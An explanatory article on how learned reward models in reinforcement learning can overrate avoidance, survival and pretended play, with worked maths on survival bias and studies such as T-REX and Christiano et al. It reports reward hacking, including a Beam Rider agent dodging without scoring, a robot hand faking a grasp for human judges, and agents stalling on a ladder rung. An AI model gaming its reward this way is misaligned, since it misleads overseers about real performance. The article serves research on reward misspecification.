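# How learned reward models rate hiding, stalling and pretended play in game-playing agents

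## What a learned reward is, and which behaviours put it to the test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more of it. In a video game the reward is usually the change in the score. Many tasks have no score, so researchers fit a function, usually a neural network, to human judgements and use its output as the reward. This function is called a learned reward, or reward model. It can be wrong in many ways. The concern here is whether it rates real play above behaviour that stays out of trouble and achieves nothing, as a score would. Games are useful for testing this because the learned reward can be checked against the game's score.

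Space Invaders can illustrate the terms used here. The player slides a laser cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of descending aliens, with a few shelters for cover. Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders*, the documentation of a version built for research, lists six actions: do nothing, fire, move right, move left, move right while firing, and move left while firing. The agent is the program that plays. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what is on the screen, and a no-op policy always chooses "do nothing". A trajectory is the record of one stretch of play, often a whole episode from the start to the end of the game. The return is the sum of rewards over a trajectory. An agent that shoots three aliens worth 10 points each and then loses its last life has a return of 30 under the true reward, which is the game's own score. Adding up the learned reward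 over the same trajectory gives a separate return, and the two returns may rank trajectories differently.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of somebody doing the task, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. The problem is that too many functions would. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that even a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration look perfect, since no other play could earn more. They also object that the usual methods search for a reward under which the demonstrator appears nearly optimal, so an agent that learns from a bad player learns to play badly too.

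Comparisons require less of people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked in which clip better things happened. The contractors could also call a tie or say they couldn't tell. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and the Atari experiments used about 5,500 answers per game. The agent trained on the learned reward while answers were still coming in, so people kept judging its latest behaviour.

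To turn such choices into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. Write r(A) for the sum of the learned rewards over all the moments in clip A. The model sets the chance that a person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the rewards add up to 1.5 in clip A, where the cannon hits an alien, and to 0.5 in clip B, where it waits behind a shelter. Then exp(1.5) is about 4.48 and exp(0.5) about 1.65, so the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 4.48 / 6.13, or 73%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the clip the person chose, which is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B. Training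 adjusts the network to shrink the total penalty over all the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that one in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and keeps any prediction from rising above 95%.

Only the difference between the sums matters. If they were 101.5 and 100.5, the prediction would still be 73%. Comparing clips of equal length therefore can't determine the reward's zero point, so it can't show whether an uneventful moment is worth slightly more or slightly less than nothing. This ambiguity is harmless for clips of equal length, but it matters when comparing whole episodes of different lengths.

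Researchers first used the method in games and simulated robotics and have since applied it to language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026, revised November) opens its chapter on reward models with the training of a Bradley-Terry model.

### Ranked demonstrations: the T-REX method

The 2019 paper by Brown and colleagues combines the two sources. Its method, T-REX, takes several demonstrations of uneven quality, ranked from worst to best, and looks for a reward that gives the better ones higher totals. This rules out the all-zero reward, which gives every demonstration the same total.

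For most of the Atari games, the researchers saved an agent at regular points during its training and recorded 12 full episodes, which they ranked by game score. This gave them 66 pairs of episodes. To make a training example, they cut one snippet from each episode in a pair. Both snippets had the same length, between 50 and 100 observations, and the one from the better episode started no earlier in the game than the other. They labelled the snippet from the better episode as preferred and trained the reward model on about 6,000 such snippet pairs, using the Bradley-Terry penalty. The labels are crude because a snippet from a good episode may come from a dull or clumsy stretch, but the hope is that the features of better play stand out over thousands of pairs.

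A new agent then trained on the finished reward without seeing the score. In seven of eight games it beat the best demonstration, averaging 1,032.5 points in Space Invaders, where the best demonstration had 600. In the eighth, Hero, a maze game with several objectives, it scored nothing. These results are the best of three training runs, so the method may not reliably do this well. A year later, in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) extended the method from one learned reward to a range of plausible ones and tested the extended version on deliberately bad play.

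### How points are won and lost

Seven Atari games recur in this research. The 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues gave contractors instructions that describe good and bad play in six of them. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists the point values for Seaquest, and its *MontezumaRevenge* page describes the seventh game, Montezuma's Revenge.

| Game | What the player is after | What the player has to avoid |
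|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Shooting aliens, with more points for the back rows | Enemy fire, which costs lives; aliens reaching the ground, which ends the game |
| Beam Rider | Shooting enemy ships | Enemy fire |
| Enduro | Passing other cars | Other cars passing |
| Breakout | Breaking coloured blocks with a ball that bounces off a paddle | Letting the ball drop off the bottom of the screen |
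| Seaquest | Shooting submarines and sharks (20 points each at first), rescuing divers (50 each at first), surfacing with oxygen to spare | Running out of air; fish and torpedoes |
| Pong | Knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle | Letting the ball past one's own paddle, which loses a point |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Collecting valuables and tools in a maze of chambers | Deadly creatures |

A mistake in Pong lowers the return directly, whereas a hit in Space Invaders takes away a life, and with it time to score, but no points. A player who survives for ten minutes without hitting an alien therefore scores zero, the same as one who dies immediately. In Breakout, a player can even survive forever by doing nothing. According to the Farama Foundation, the game stays frozen until the player presses the fire button, so the screen doesn't change, no reward arrives and the episode never ends.

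### Avoidance and pretended play

Avoidance behaviour is play that escapes harm but scores little or nothing, such as hiding, fleeing or stalling. In pretended play, the player moves and shoots but avoids whatever earns points. For their 2020 study, Brown and colleagues had one author play the games by hand to record clear examples of both. In Space Invaders, the author hid behind a shelter without firing, kept moving to dodge the lasers, or fired but deliberately missed. In Beam Rider, the author moved and shot as much as possible while trying not to hit any enemy. In Enduro, the author kept the car level with the last car in the race.

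These behaviours are hard for a learned reward to judge because they look mostly like good play. The Atari networks in these studies rate four successive screen images at a time. Four images of a cannon sliding out of the way of a laser look much the same whether the player is fleeing or lining up the next shot. Good players also spend much of their time dodging, moving and waiting, and the moments when a landed shot sets them apart are few. In some games hits leave a lasting trace, such as the thinning rows of aliens in Space Invaders. Beam Rider has a counter of remaining enemies that would help, but the researchers blanked it out along with the score because the network could have learned to rely on the counter and ignore the play.

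The training data make the problem worse. An agent usually gets better at dodging and scoring together as it trains, so ranking its episodes from worst to best can't show which skill led to a higher rank. A 2019 study by Brown and colleagues gives a possible example of the result. They searched recorded episodes for the moment that each learned reward valued most. In Beam Rider, it was the destruction of an enemy ship, while in Seaquest it was the submarine in fairly safe water with no threat nearby, a scene that a purely evasive player could produce repeatedly. One image doesn't determine how whole episodes rank, but it is a reason to test evasive play in Seaquest.

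The 2020 paper calls some of its test policies "deceptive", a word that describes how play looks to a human or machine judge, not what the agent intends. The author at the controls in Beam Rider was pretending on purpose, but a trained agent can arrive at similar play with no such purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only seemed to hold it. Training strengthens whatever movements draw favourable judgements, which explains this behaviour without any wish to mislead. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

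### Ranking errors and reward hacking

A learned reward makes a ranking error when it gives a higher return to one of two recorded behaviours and the true reward gives a higher return to the other. A tester can look for such errors without training anything, by collecting behaviours, adding up both rewards for each and comparing the two rankings.

In reward hacking, an agent training on a learned reward finds behaviour that raises that reward without raising the true reward, and that may even lower it. In the 2020 study by Brown and colleagues, an agent trained on an early version of their learned reward for Beam Rider learned to alternate between pressing left and right, which kept its ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes. It survived for a very long time, but over 2,000 steps it scored 2.2 points on average, against about 2,135 for an agent trained on the game's score.

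Someone listing behaviours to test would probably not have thought of that one. A learned reward can rank every behaviour on a tester's list correctly and still overrate one that only an agent in training will find. It can also contain a permanent ranking error that does no damage, because no agent ever comes near the overrated behaviour. A ranking test and a training run therefore measure different things, and neither can replace the other.

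Surprising behaviour is not always reward hacking. In Q\*bert, the T-REX agent found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations had shown. It averaged over 32,000 points, while the best demonstration scored 800. The true reward went up, so this was good play by the definition used here.

### The score as truth, and where it fails

All of these judgements rely on the game's score as the ground truth. The game computes the score exactly for any trajectory, with no extra work, and researchers can hide it from the learner and use it afterwards as a check. In Space Invaders or Pong, a high score is also nearly the same as the object of the game.

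A higher game score does not always mean more progress. NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which the player must fetch an amulet from some fifty levels down and carry it back to the surface, which players call ascending. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which turned the game into a research tool, chose the in-game score as the best measure for comparing methods, but doubted that a reward based on it would be enough to train agents to solve the game. Results from a public competition the next year supported that doubt. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions and then by median score. No agent came close to ascending, so median score determined the ranking. Several entries kept their characters in the top levels of the dungeon, away from dangerous monsters, and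 many of those characters starved, probably in part because food runs out for a player who doesn't explore. The organisers concluded that many teams had raised the score at the expense of progress.

Dharna and colleagues describe the same episode as agents learning to "camp" in the early levels and kill monsters there. The competition report attributes at least some of it to deliberate restrictions by the teams, several of which had written their bots' rules by hand. Either way, camping is cautious play that the true reward itself overrates. If a learned reward ranked a camping agent below one that pressed on into the dungeon, the ranking could count as an error when measured against the score and still correctly reflect which agent played better. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) allows for this in NetHack by training its agents on the score but also reporting a separate measure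 of progress towards winning.

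## Checking how episode length enters the learned reward

If a learned reward stays slightly above zero even when nothing happens, an agent can earn a high return just by staying alive. This bias toward long episodes, regardless of what happens in them, is called survival bias. Comparing clips of equal length can't prevent it, because such comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point.

### A constant that cancels in clips and counts in episodes

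Take any learned reward and add the same constant c at every step. In a clip of k steps, the total rises by kc, which cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two clips:

(r(A) + kc) − (r(B) + kc) = r(A) − r(B)

All values of c therefore fit the answers equally well, and collecting more answers doesn't help.

Whole episodes differ in length, so there the constant counts. An episode of T steps gains cT. Suppose that a shooter in Space Invaders destroys 10 aliens in 600 steps. A hider destroys none but lasts 938 steps, which is how long the hiding demonstration recorded by Brown and colleagues lasted. If the learned reward gives one point per alien plus c per step, the returns are:

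- shooter: 10 + 600c
- hider: 938c

The hider ranks higher once 338c exceeds 10, or c exceeds about 0.03. A constant worth about one alien every 34 steps is enough to reverse the ranking.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show this more generally in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. When episodes can end at different times, two rewards that differ by a constant can have different best policies, even though they predict the same choices between clips. In their example, an agent in a grid loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points per step means the agent gains one point per step instead, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

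After training on equal-length clips, a tester can check this by adding a few different constants to the learned reward and ranking the test behaviours again with each one. The human answers fit all of these versions equally well. If a constant that is small compared with the reward for a hit moves hiding above shooting, the original ranking depended on a number that the human answers did not determine.

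### Comparing whole episodes

If the training data rank whole episodes, the two lengths no longer match, and the difference between the totals becomes

r(A) − r(B) + c(T_A − T_B)

Now c changes the predictions, so training can adjust it, but may give it the wrong value. When the better demonstrations also last longer, a positive c makes the observed ranking more probable. Only a long bad episode or a short good one would be evidence against a positive c.

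In Beam Rider, episode length and quality of play can rise together. Brown and colleagues saved an agent at four points in its training, when its average scores were 481, 703, 1,829 and 2,587 and its average episode lengths were 1,373, 1,413, 2,390 and 2,965 steps. A reward of 0.01 per step, whatever is on the screen, would give returns of 13.7, 14.1, 23.9 and 29.7, which rank the four versions correctly. A no-op policy would get about 1,000, because it survives until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps. For this reason, Brown and colleagues suspected that the learned reward included a small positive reward per step, and they expected most learned rewards for Atari to encourage longer play.

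Any feature that stays positive on most screens or grows with time is enough to produce this effect, even without an explicit constant in the network. Brown and colleagues noticed that many of the features their network learned in Breakout seemed to measure how much time had passed.

Bayesian REX, the method in the same paper, scores each candidate reward by its ranking likelihood, the probability that the candidate gives to the known ranking of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues obscure the problem by describing this likelihood as "invariant to affine transformations of the rewards", which multiply by one constant and add another. Adding 5 to the return of every episode leaves the likelihood unchanged because the differences between returns stay the same, but adding 0.03 to the reward at every step can change those differences. For the shooter and the hider above, it moves the difference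 from 10 to −0.14, and the predicted chance that the shooter ranks higher falls from over 99.99% to 47%. Multiplication changes the likelihood too. For example, doubling a difference of 1 raises the prediction from 73% to 88%.

This matters because the remark defends a restriction on the candidate rewards. Bayesian REX rejects any reward that gives the worst demonstration a negative return, and Brown and colleagues argue that this merely shifts the range of the returns. But a reward that accumulates step by step can't, in general, shift long and short episodes by the same amount. If the worst demonstration hits 5 aliens in 500 steps, at one point each, the restriction rules out adding a constant below −0.01 at each step but allows any positive constant. It therefore favours survival bias.

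### Always positive, always negative, or neutral

The same fault appears in adversarial imitation learning, which learns from unranked demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a move is the demonstrator's, and a higher D increases the agent's reward. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) compared three formulas for that reward in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*.

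| Reward | Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Negative | log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Neutral | log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rise with D, so they all give more reward to moves that look more like the demonstrator's, but they treat extra steps differently. The positive formula adds reward at every step, which favours survival. The negative formula subtracts reward at every step, which favours ending the episode by the quickest route, even a bad one, an effect Jena and colleagues call termination bias.

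Their argument for survival bias uses discounting, the usual practice of making later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its value. Imagine a perfect discriminator that gives 1 for the demonstrator's move and 0 for any other, and an agent one move away from its goal. If it finishes, it collects 1 and the episode ends. It can also alternate wrong and right moves forever, and collect

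0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

The loop's discounted return exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the return is about 50, so the agent does far better by never finishing. If a wrong move earns −1 instead of 0, as with a neutral reward, the loop's return is about −0.5 and finishing is better.

Jena and colleagues then tested the formulas in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends early only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three tasks, an episode can also end early in failure. In GoToDoor, the episode ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches either the goal or the lava. The demonstrations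 were 1,000 episodes of about ten moves each from a trained agent. Every success rate below comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| Constant −0.69, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |

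With the positive reward, episodes always ran to the time limit. The negative reward produced slightly shorter episodes than the neutral one but fewer successes, as expected from termination bias, although some of these gaps are small for 60 test episodes. In the bottom row, the agent received −0.69 at every step and learned nothing from the demonstrations, yet it solved Empty every time and DistShift in two episodes out of three. A tester who saw only those success rates might conclude that the learned reward captured the task.

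Wang and Li (2021) got quite different results in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, where they tested eight formulas on six simulated robots. On their scale, good imitation scores about 1 and failure about 0. The positive formula scored between 0.91 and 1.10 on all six robots. The negative one scored near 0 on four of them: Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and BipedalWalker. The neutral one failed on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d and gave inconsistent results on BipedalWalker. Wang and Li concluded that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought.

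The differences between the robots suggest a narrower conclusion, that a survival bonus helps when moving badly can end an episode early. Those four can fall over or otherwise cut an episode short, so staying in it is a large part of the task. In the remaining two, HalfCheetah and Reacher, only a time limit ends the episode. Every episode then has the same length, so a constant bonus adds the same total to each, and all eight formulas scored at least 0.88. Episode length doesn't explain every result, because the neutral formula did well on BipedalWalker when Wang and Li switched to a different training algorithm. A bigger bonus doesn't always help either, since one positive formula that never fell below 1 per step scored −0.01 on Ant and 0.24 on Walker2d.

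Arcade games fall between the grid worlds and the walking robots. In Space Invaders, an agent must stay alive to get a high score, but survival earns no points by itself. A reward with survival bias may therefore be good enough for training a decent player and still overrate an agent that hides.

Recent work still has to correct for the constant. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) trains simulated drivers with an adversarial reward. Its discriminator usually classifies the simulated drivers correctly, which makes their average reward negative, and a stronger discriminator makes it more negative. Crashing or leaving the road ends the episode, so a stronger discriminator gives drivers less incentive to avoid either. The paper adds an offset to the reward, which in effect sets c by hand, and recalculates it in each round of training to bring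 the average reward to a chosen target.

*Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds a related error in agents that learn to reach goals without human feedback. When failure ends an episode, the agent loses all the steps that would have followed. The standard method ignores this loss, so it overestimates the agent's prospects. Two corrections for the lost steps improved both survival and success in navigation and movement tasks.

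### Hiding the end of the episode

Christiano and colleagues avoided episodes of varying length because an agent can learn about the task from how an episode ends. If an episode stops when a robot falls over, the agent can learn that falling matters without any human answer, which would confound a test of learning from human answers alone. In the Atari games, they hid both the loss of a life and the end of the game from the agent. The game still restarted, but the agent experienced continuous play.

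In such a stream the constant does no harm, provided that training discounts later rewards. From any moment on, it adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

With the discount factor of 0.99 that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari, a constant c added to the reward at every step adds 100c to the discounted return. This amount is the same whether the agent shoots, hides or dies, because a new game begins after each death and the agent keeps receiving the constant. An agent that treats death as the end collects only about 9.6c if it dies after 10 steps, so a positive c gives it a reason to stay alive that is unrelated to the score.

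This protects the agent's training but not a later ranking test, because adding up the learned reward over separate episodes brings cT back in. A fair comparison uses the same number of steps for each behaviour, which is why Brown and colleagues later cut their Space Invaders recordings to equal length.

Hiding the end of an episode also means that the agent loses little by dying, so Christiano and colleagues replaced the ending with a penalty. For the robots, they penalised leaving a range of positions, which would otherwise have ended the episode. In Atari runs where a program answered the comparisons according to the score, they counted the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong. The reward model had to learn this penalty from the comparisons.

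Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept this arrangement in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface for air, their agent never learned to surface in any version of the training. They explain that the agent gained more from the extra time it could spend shooting underwater than it lost from the small penalty for losing a game. Suppose that a trip to the surface takes as long as hitting three enemies, and that the penalty for losing equals the reward for hitting two. The agent then gets more reward by running out of air, since a new game starts straight away.

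The agent ended up with about 500 points, while one trained on the true reward reached 12,400. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because the second agent saw the score at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the first agent's play. Ibarz and colleagues also attribute the gap to the comparisons' failure to convey how much more it is worth to surface with a full load of divers than to shoot enemies. Still, the first agent didn't learn to surface even though it had human demonstrations averaging 74,374 points.

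In Seaquest, the agent valued staying alive too little, which is the opposite of survival bias. A larger penalty for dying might have made surfacing for air worthwhile. In a game like Space Invaders, where coming out to shoot is risky, the same penalty would make hiding more attractive.

### Fixing the length or the zero point

Another precaution is to give every episode the same length, so that c adds the same amount to each return. If the game restarts after an early death and the learned reward keeps running, c keeps accumulating and cancels when returns are compared. If the software instead assigns zero reward to the remaining steps, only the steps before death earn c, which reintroduces survival bias.

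Setting rewards to zero after an episode ends helps identify the constant c when those zeros also appear in the comparisons. Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game on a grid, where reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode. Workers recruited online compared clips of three moves. In some pairs one clip ended early, and the learned reward for its missing moves was fixed at zero. Adding c to the reward for each move actually made then changes the difference between a one-move clip and a three-move clip by 2c, so the workers' answers contain information about c.

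Without the pairs that had early endings, the reward learned with the Bradley-Terry model led to an average return of −12.7, on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best play scores 1. When Knox and colleagues included those pairs, they could split the answers into five or ten parts and get near-optimal play from each part alone. They also tried a different model of human choice, in which people judge a clip by how far its moves fall short of the best available ones. This model scored 0.999 even without the early endings, because adding a constant to the reward can change which moves are best and so change the model's predictions.

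Valuing the time after an episode at zero is an assumption about what people think, as Knox and colleagues admit. Someone comparing deliveries may feel that an early finish frees the agent for another job, which would make that time worth more than zero.

Many researchers settle the constant by normalising, which means shifting and scaling the learned reward until it has a chosen average and spread. Christiano and colleagues set the average to zero because their comparisons didn't determine it. Ibarz and colleagues did the same over all the labelled clips, and repeated it every 100,000 steps. An average moment then scores zero, so the score for hiding depends on the other clips. Hiding ends up below zero if the clips are full of hits, which raise the average, and above zero if they are full of deaths, as they may be early in training. This shift doesn't change the best policy in a continuous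 stream, but in separate episodes it can decide whether the hider earns the most reward. Knox and colleagues object that researchers who normalise don't discuss what the choice assumes about the task.

Any processing of the learned reward just before training is also worth checking. According to Brown and colleagues, T-REX passed its learned reward through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, so every step earned a positive reward, as it did for the agents that never finished in MiniGrid. For Bayesian REX, they used the raw reward because it gave better results.

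Some reward-learning software now guards against the problem. Jena and colleagues built their experiments on *imitation*, an open-source library of reward-learning methods. By default, its training routines stop with an error if episodes differ in length, and users must turn off the check to continue.

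## Checking what the labels and demonstrations taught

A learned reward can overrate avoidance even when every episode has the same length, because the human feedback may favour it. The comparisons may contain too few examples of scoring. The people making them may care about something other than the score, reward an agent for being well placed instead of for getting results, or see too little to tell good play from bad. A tester can check the labelled clips for these problems before training an agent.

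### Events missing from the comparisons

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training. To find out how much this mattered, they also trained agents on comparisons collected only at the beginning. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which could lead to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events over and over.

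A program answered about 5,000 of these comparisons per game according to the game's score, so careless labelling can't explain the result. The researchers blame the choice of clips. An agent reaches different situations as it improves, and clips from early in training show only what an unskilled agent does. A reward model fitted to them captures only part of the true reward, and an agent that maximises that part can behave very strangely.

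A beginner at Pong presumably loses many points and wins few. If the early clips show lost points but no won ones, the network can learn from the comparisons that losing a point is worse than keeping the ball in play, but it learns nothing about winning one. It could rank every early clip correctly and still treat a won point like any other moment. An endless volley and a 21–0 win would then both have a learned return of 0, although their true returns are 0 and 21. The agent would have no reason to try for a winning shot, and because trying risks a miss, the volley would be safer.

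A tester should count how many labelled clips contain each event that changes the score, because the total number of comparisons doesn't show whether an event is missing or rare. Ibarz and colleagues found that in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a detective game, many pairs had no points in either clip. The program that labelled the pairs called these ties, so they carried little information about what earns points.

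Comparisons can also fail to show how much an event is worth. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing a reward of 10 with one of 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if other comparisons happen to link the small and large rewards through ones in between. If it underrates a rare large reward, the agent has less reason to take risks to get it.

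Demonstrations can also leave out important strategies. Scores in Breakout depend heavily on whether the agent discovers how to tunnel through the blocks and send the ball behind the wall, which the human demonstrator never did. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues automatically labelled clips from the demonstrations as better than clips of the agent's early play. This raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent rarely finds points by chance, but lowered them in Breakout.

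### Labellers who want something other than the score

In the 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, a program answered the comparisons in some runs and human contractors answered them in others. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over the training. Shorter schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. The contractors answered in some of the runs with 6,800 and 3,400 comparisons. Compared with the program's answers, theirs led to similar results in most games, better results only in Beam Rider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

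In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors punished deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. The program's answers also included a penalty for the end of a game, so a penalty for dying doesn't always make an agent passive. The size or frequency of the penalty probably matters.

In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Ibarz and colleagues found that an agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit, so this preference did not always favor cautious play with long volleys.

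The instructions may be partly to blame. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they could see in the clip, as in the 2017 study. For Breakout, the guide that Christiano and colleagues wrote for that study lists hitting the ball ahead of breaking blocks. For Space Invaders and Beam Rider, it describes shooting an enemy as "good" and getting shot as "very bad". Suppose a labeller takes this to mean +1 for a hit and −10 for a death. An agent that leaves its shelter, hits four aliens and dies half the time gets 4 − 5 = −1 on average, while one that stays hidden gets 0. In the game itself, the agent that comes out would score higher. For Pong, though, the guide mentions only winning and losing points, so the contractors seem to have added the preference for hits themselves.

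Mistakes also play a part. Between 5 and 10% of the contractors' answers were wrong. When Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to the program's answers, error rates in that range did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, so the poor result there has at least two causes. Each human-labelled setting was run only once, against three times for the program, so small differences between human and program labelling could be chance.

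The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This preference could have encouraged exploration, but it created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

Human labels that differ from the game's score can also help. In Enduro, an agent trained on the score struggles because it rarely overtakes a car by chance. The contractors in the 2017 study tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers did better than the one trained on the score.

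Christiano and colleagues also trained an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars, which the game's score doesn't reward. They used about 1,300 comparisons, which they answered themselves. The agent stayed almost exactly level for much of the episode, although changes in the background confused it. In 2020, Brown and colleagues recorded themselves doing nearly the same thing, driving level with the last car, as an example of pretended play. A reward model trained to favour staying level should rank that play highly, but one trained for racing should not. A tester therefore needs to know what the labellers were asked to reward before calling a high rank an error.

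If the score is available, a tester can apply it to the labelled clips and list the pairs where it disagrees with the labellers. Random mistakes should be spread over all kinds of events. If most of the disagreements involve deaths, the labellers probably had an aim other than raising the score.

### Rewarding promising situations

Standing at the top of a ladder earns no points, but a labeller may still favour it if the ladder leads to a key. The reward of a situation is what the agent earns there immediately, while its value also includes what the agent can expect to earn afterwards if it plays as well as possible. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study what happens when a learned reward conflates reward with value.

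The main example has three states: a waiting area with a reward of 0, a middle state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, say 20. Each attempt to leave the waiting area succeeds with a small probability, say 1%. From the middle state, the agent can go on to the goal or stay. The goal leads back to the waiting area. With these numbers, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Staying in the middle state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

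Suppose the learned reward gives the middle step +1 instead of −1. A full round earns 21 points in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the middle step earns 1 point per step. An agent trained on this reward stays there forever because, although the goal is still worth twenty times as much as the middle step, the agent can't reach it often enough.

A little confusion is enough to cause this. With these numbers, the value is 18.6 points higher at the middle step than in the waiting area, and 19.8 points higher at the goal than in the waiting area. If the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value, a 7% weight on the value makes staying the best policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that an even smaller weight is enough if the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to reach.

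Such a mixture can come from ordinary comparisons. Suppose people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the situation at the end. The usual method assumes they consider only the rewards, so it counts the value as reward. In the extreme case, people compare single steps from the same starting point. If unlimited comparisons link all the situations, the learned reward then equals the value plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

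The example suggests two warning signs. One is a high reward that the agent can't collect often. The other is a promising situation that the agent can easily stay in or return to, but where it earns much less than average. A good firing position in Space Invaders fits the second sign but not clearly the first, since there are usually more aliens to shoot.

Marklund and colleagues take their game examples from the 2018 study. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. As they describe the game, completing the level ends it, so the agent can earn that reward only once but can stand on the rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent did what looks a lot like pretended play, moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

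These examples don't show that human anticipation was the cause. The agents were trained on frozen reward models, which Ibarz and colleagues took from the best of several runs. Each human-labelled setting had only one run, so the labels behind these reward models probably came from the program and involved no anticipation.

Another possible explanation is that one label for a 25-step clip doesn't show which step earned the points, so the reward model may give some of the credit to earlier steps. Christiano and colleagues noticed that their method gives positive rewards to whatever usually comes before a high reward. A reward model can therefore learn to value those earlier steps for their own sake, even if every label is correct.

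A tester can check the timing of learned rewards by comparing them with the true rewards over stretches of different lengths, as Ibarz and colleagues did with 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two agree over long stretches but not over short ones, the model may be placing rewards at the wrong moments. An agent can exploit this by repeating the steps that lead up to a true reward without ever earning it.

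### Judging decisions instead of results

People may also compare clips by how well the agent chose its actions. In their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid where the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so a model based on summed rewards predicts that people will be indifferent. But if the agent starts five steps from the goal, it ends the first clip three steps away and the second seven steps away, so moving away lowers the best possible total for the whole trip by four points. In another example, a car races towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. A second car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The sum of rewards favours the first car, although most people would probably prefer the second.

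The alternative model of human choice that Knox and colleagues tested ranks the better decision higher in both examples. In their delivery game, it also predicted people's real choices better than the sum of rewards did.

This model uses the advantage, which compares an action with the best one available at that moment. The best action has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative values. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if people judge decisions, the usual method learns the advantage, which researchers then mistake for the reward.

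If the model learned the advantage perfectly, the mistake would be harmless. An agent could collect at most 0, and only by always choosing a best action. In the three-situation example, staying at the middle step has an advantage of about −1.19 per step, while going on to the goal has 0, so the agent moves on. Using the exact advantage as a reward therefore discourages the stalling that using the value can encourage.

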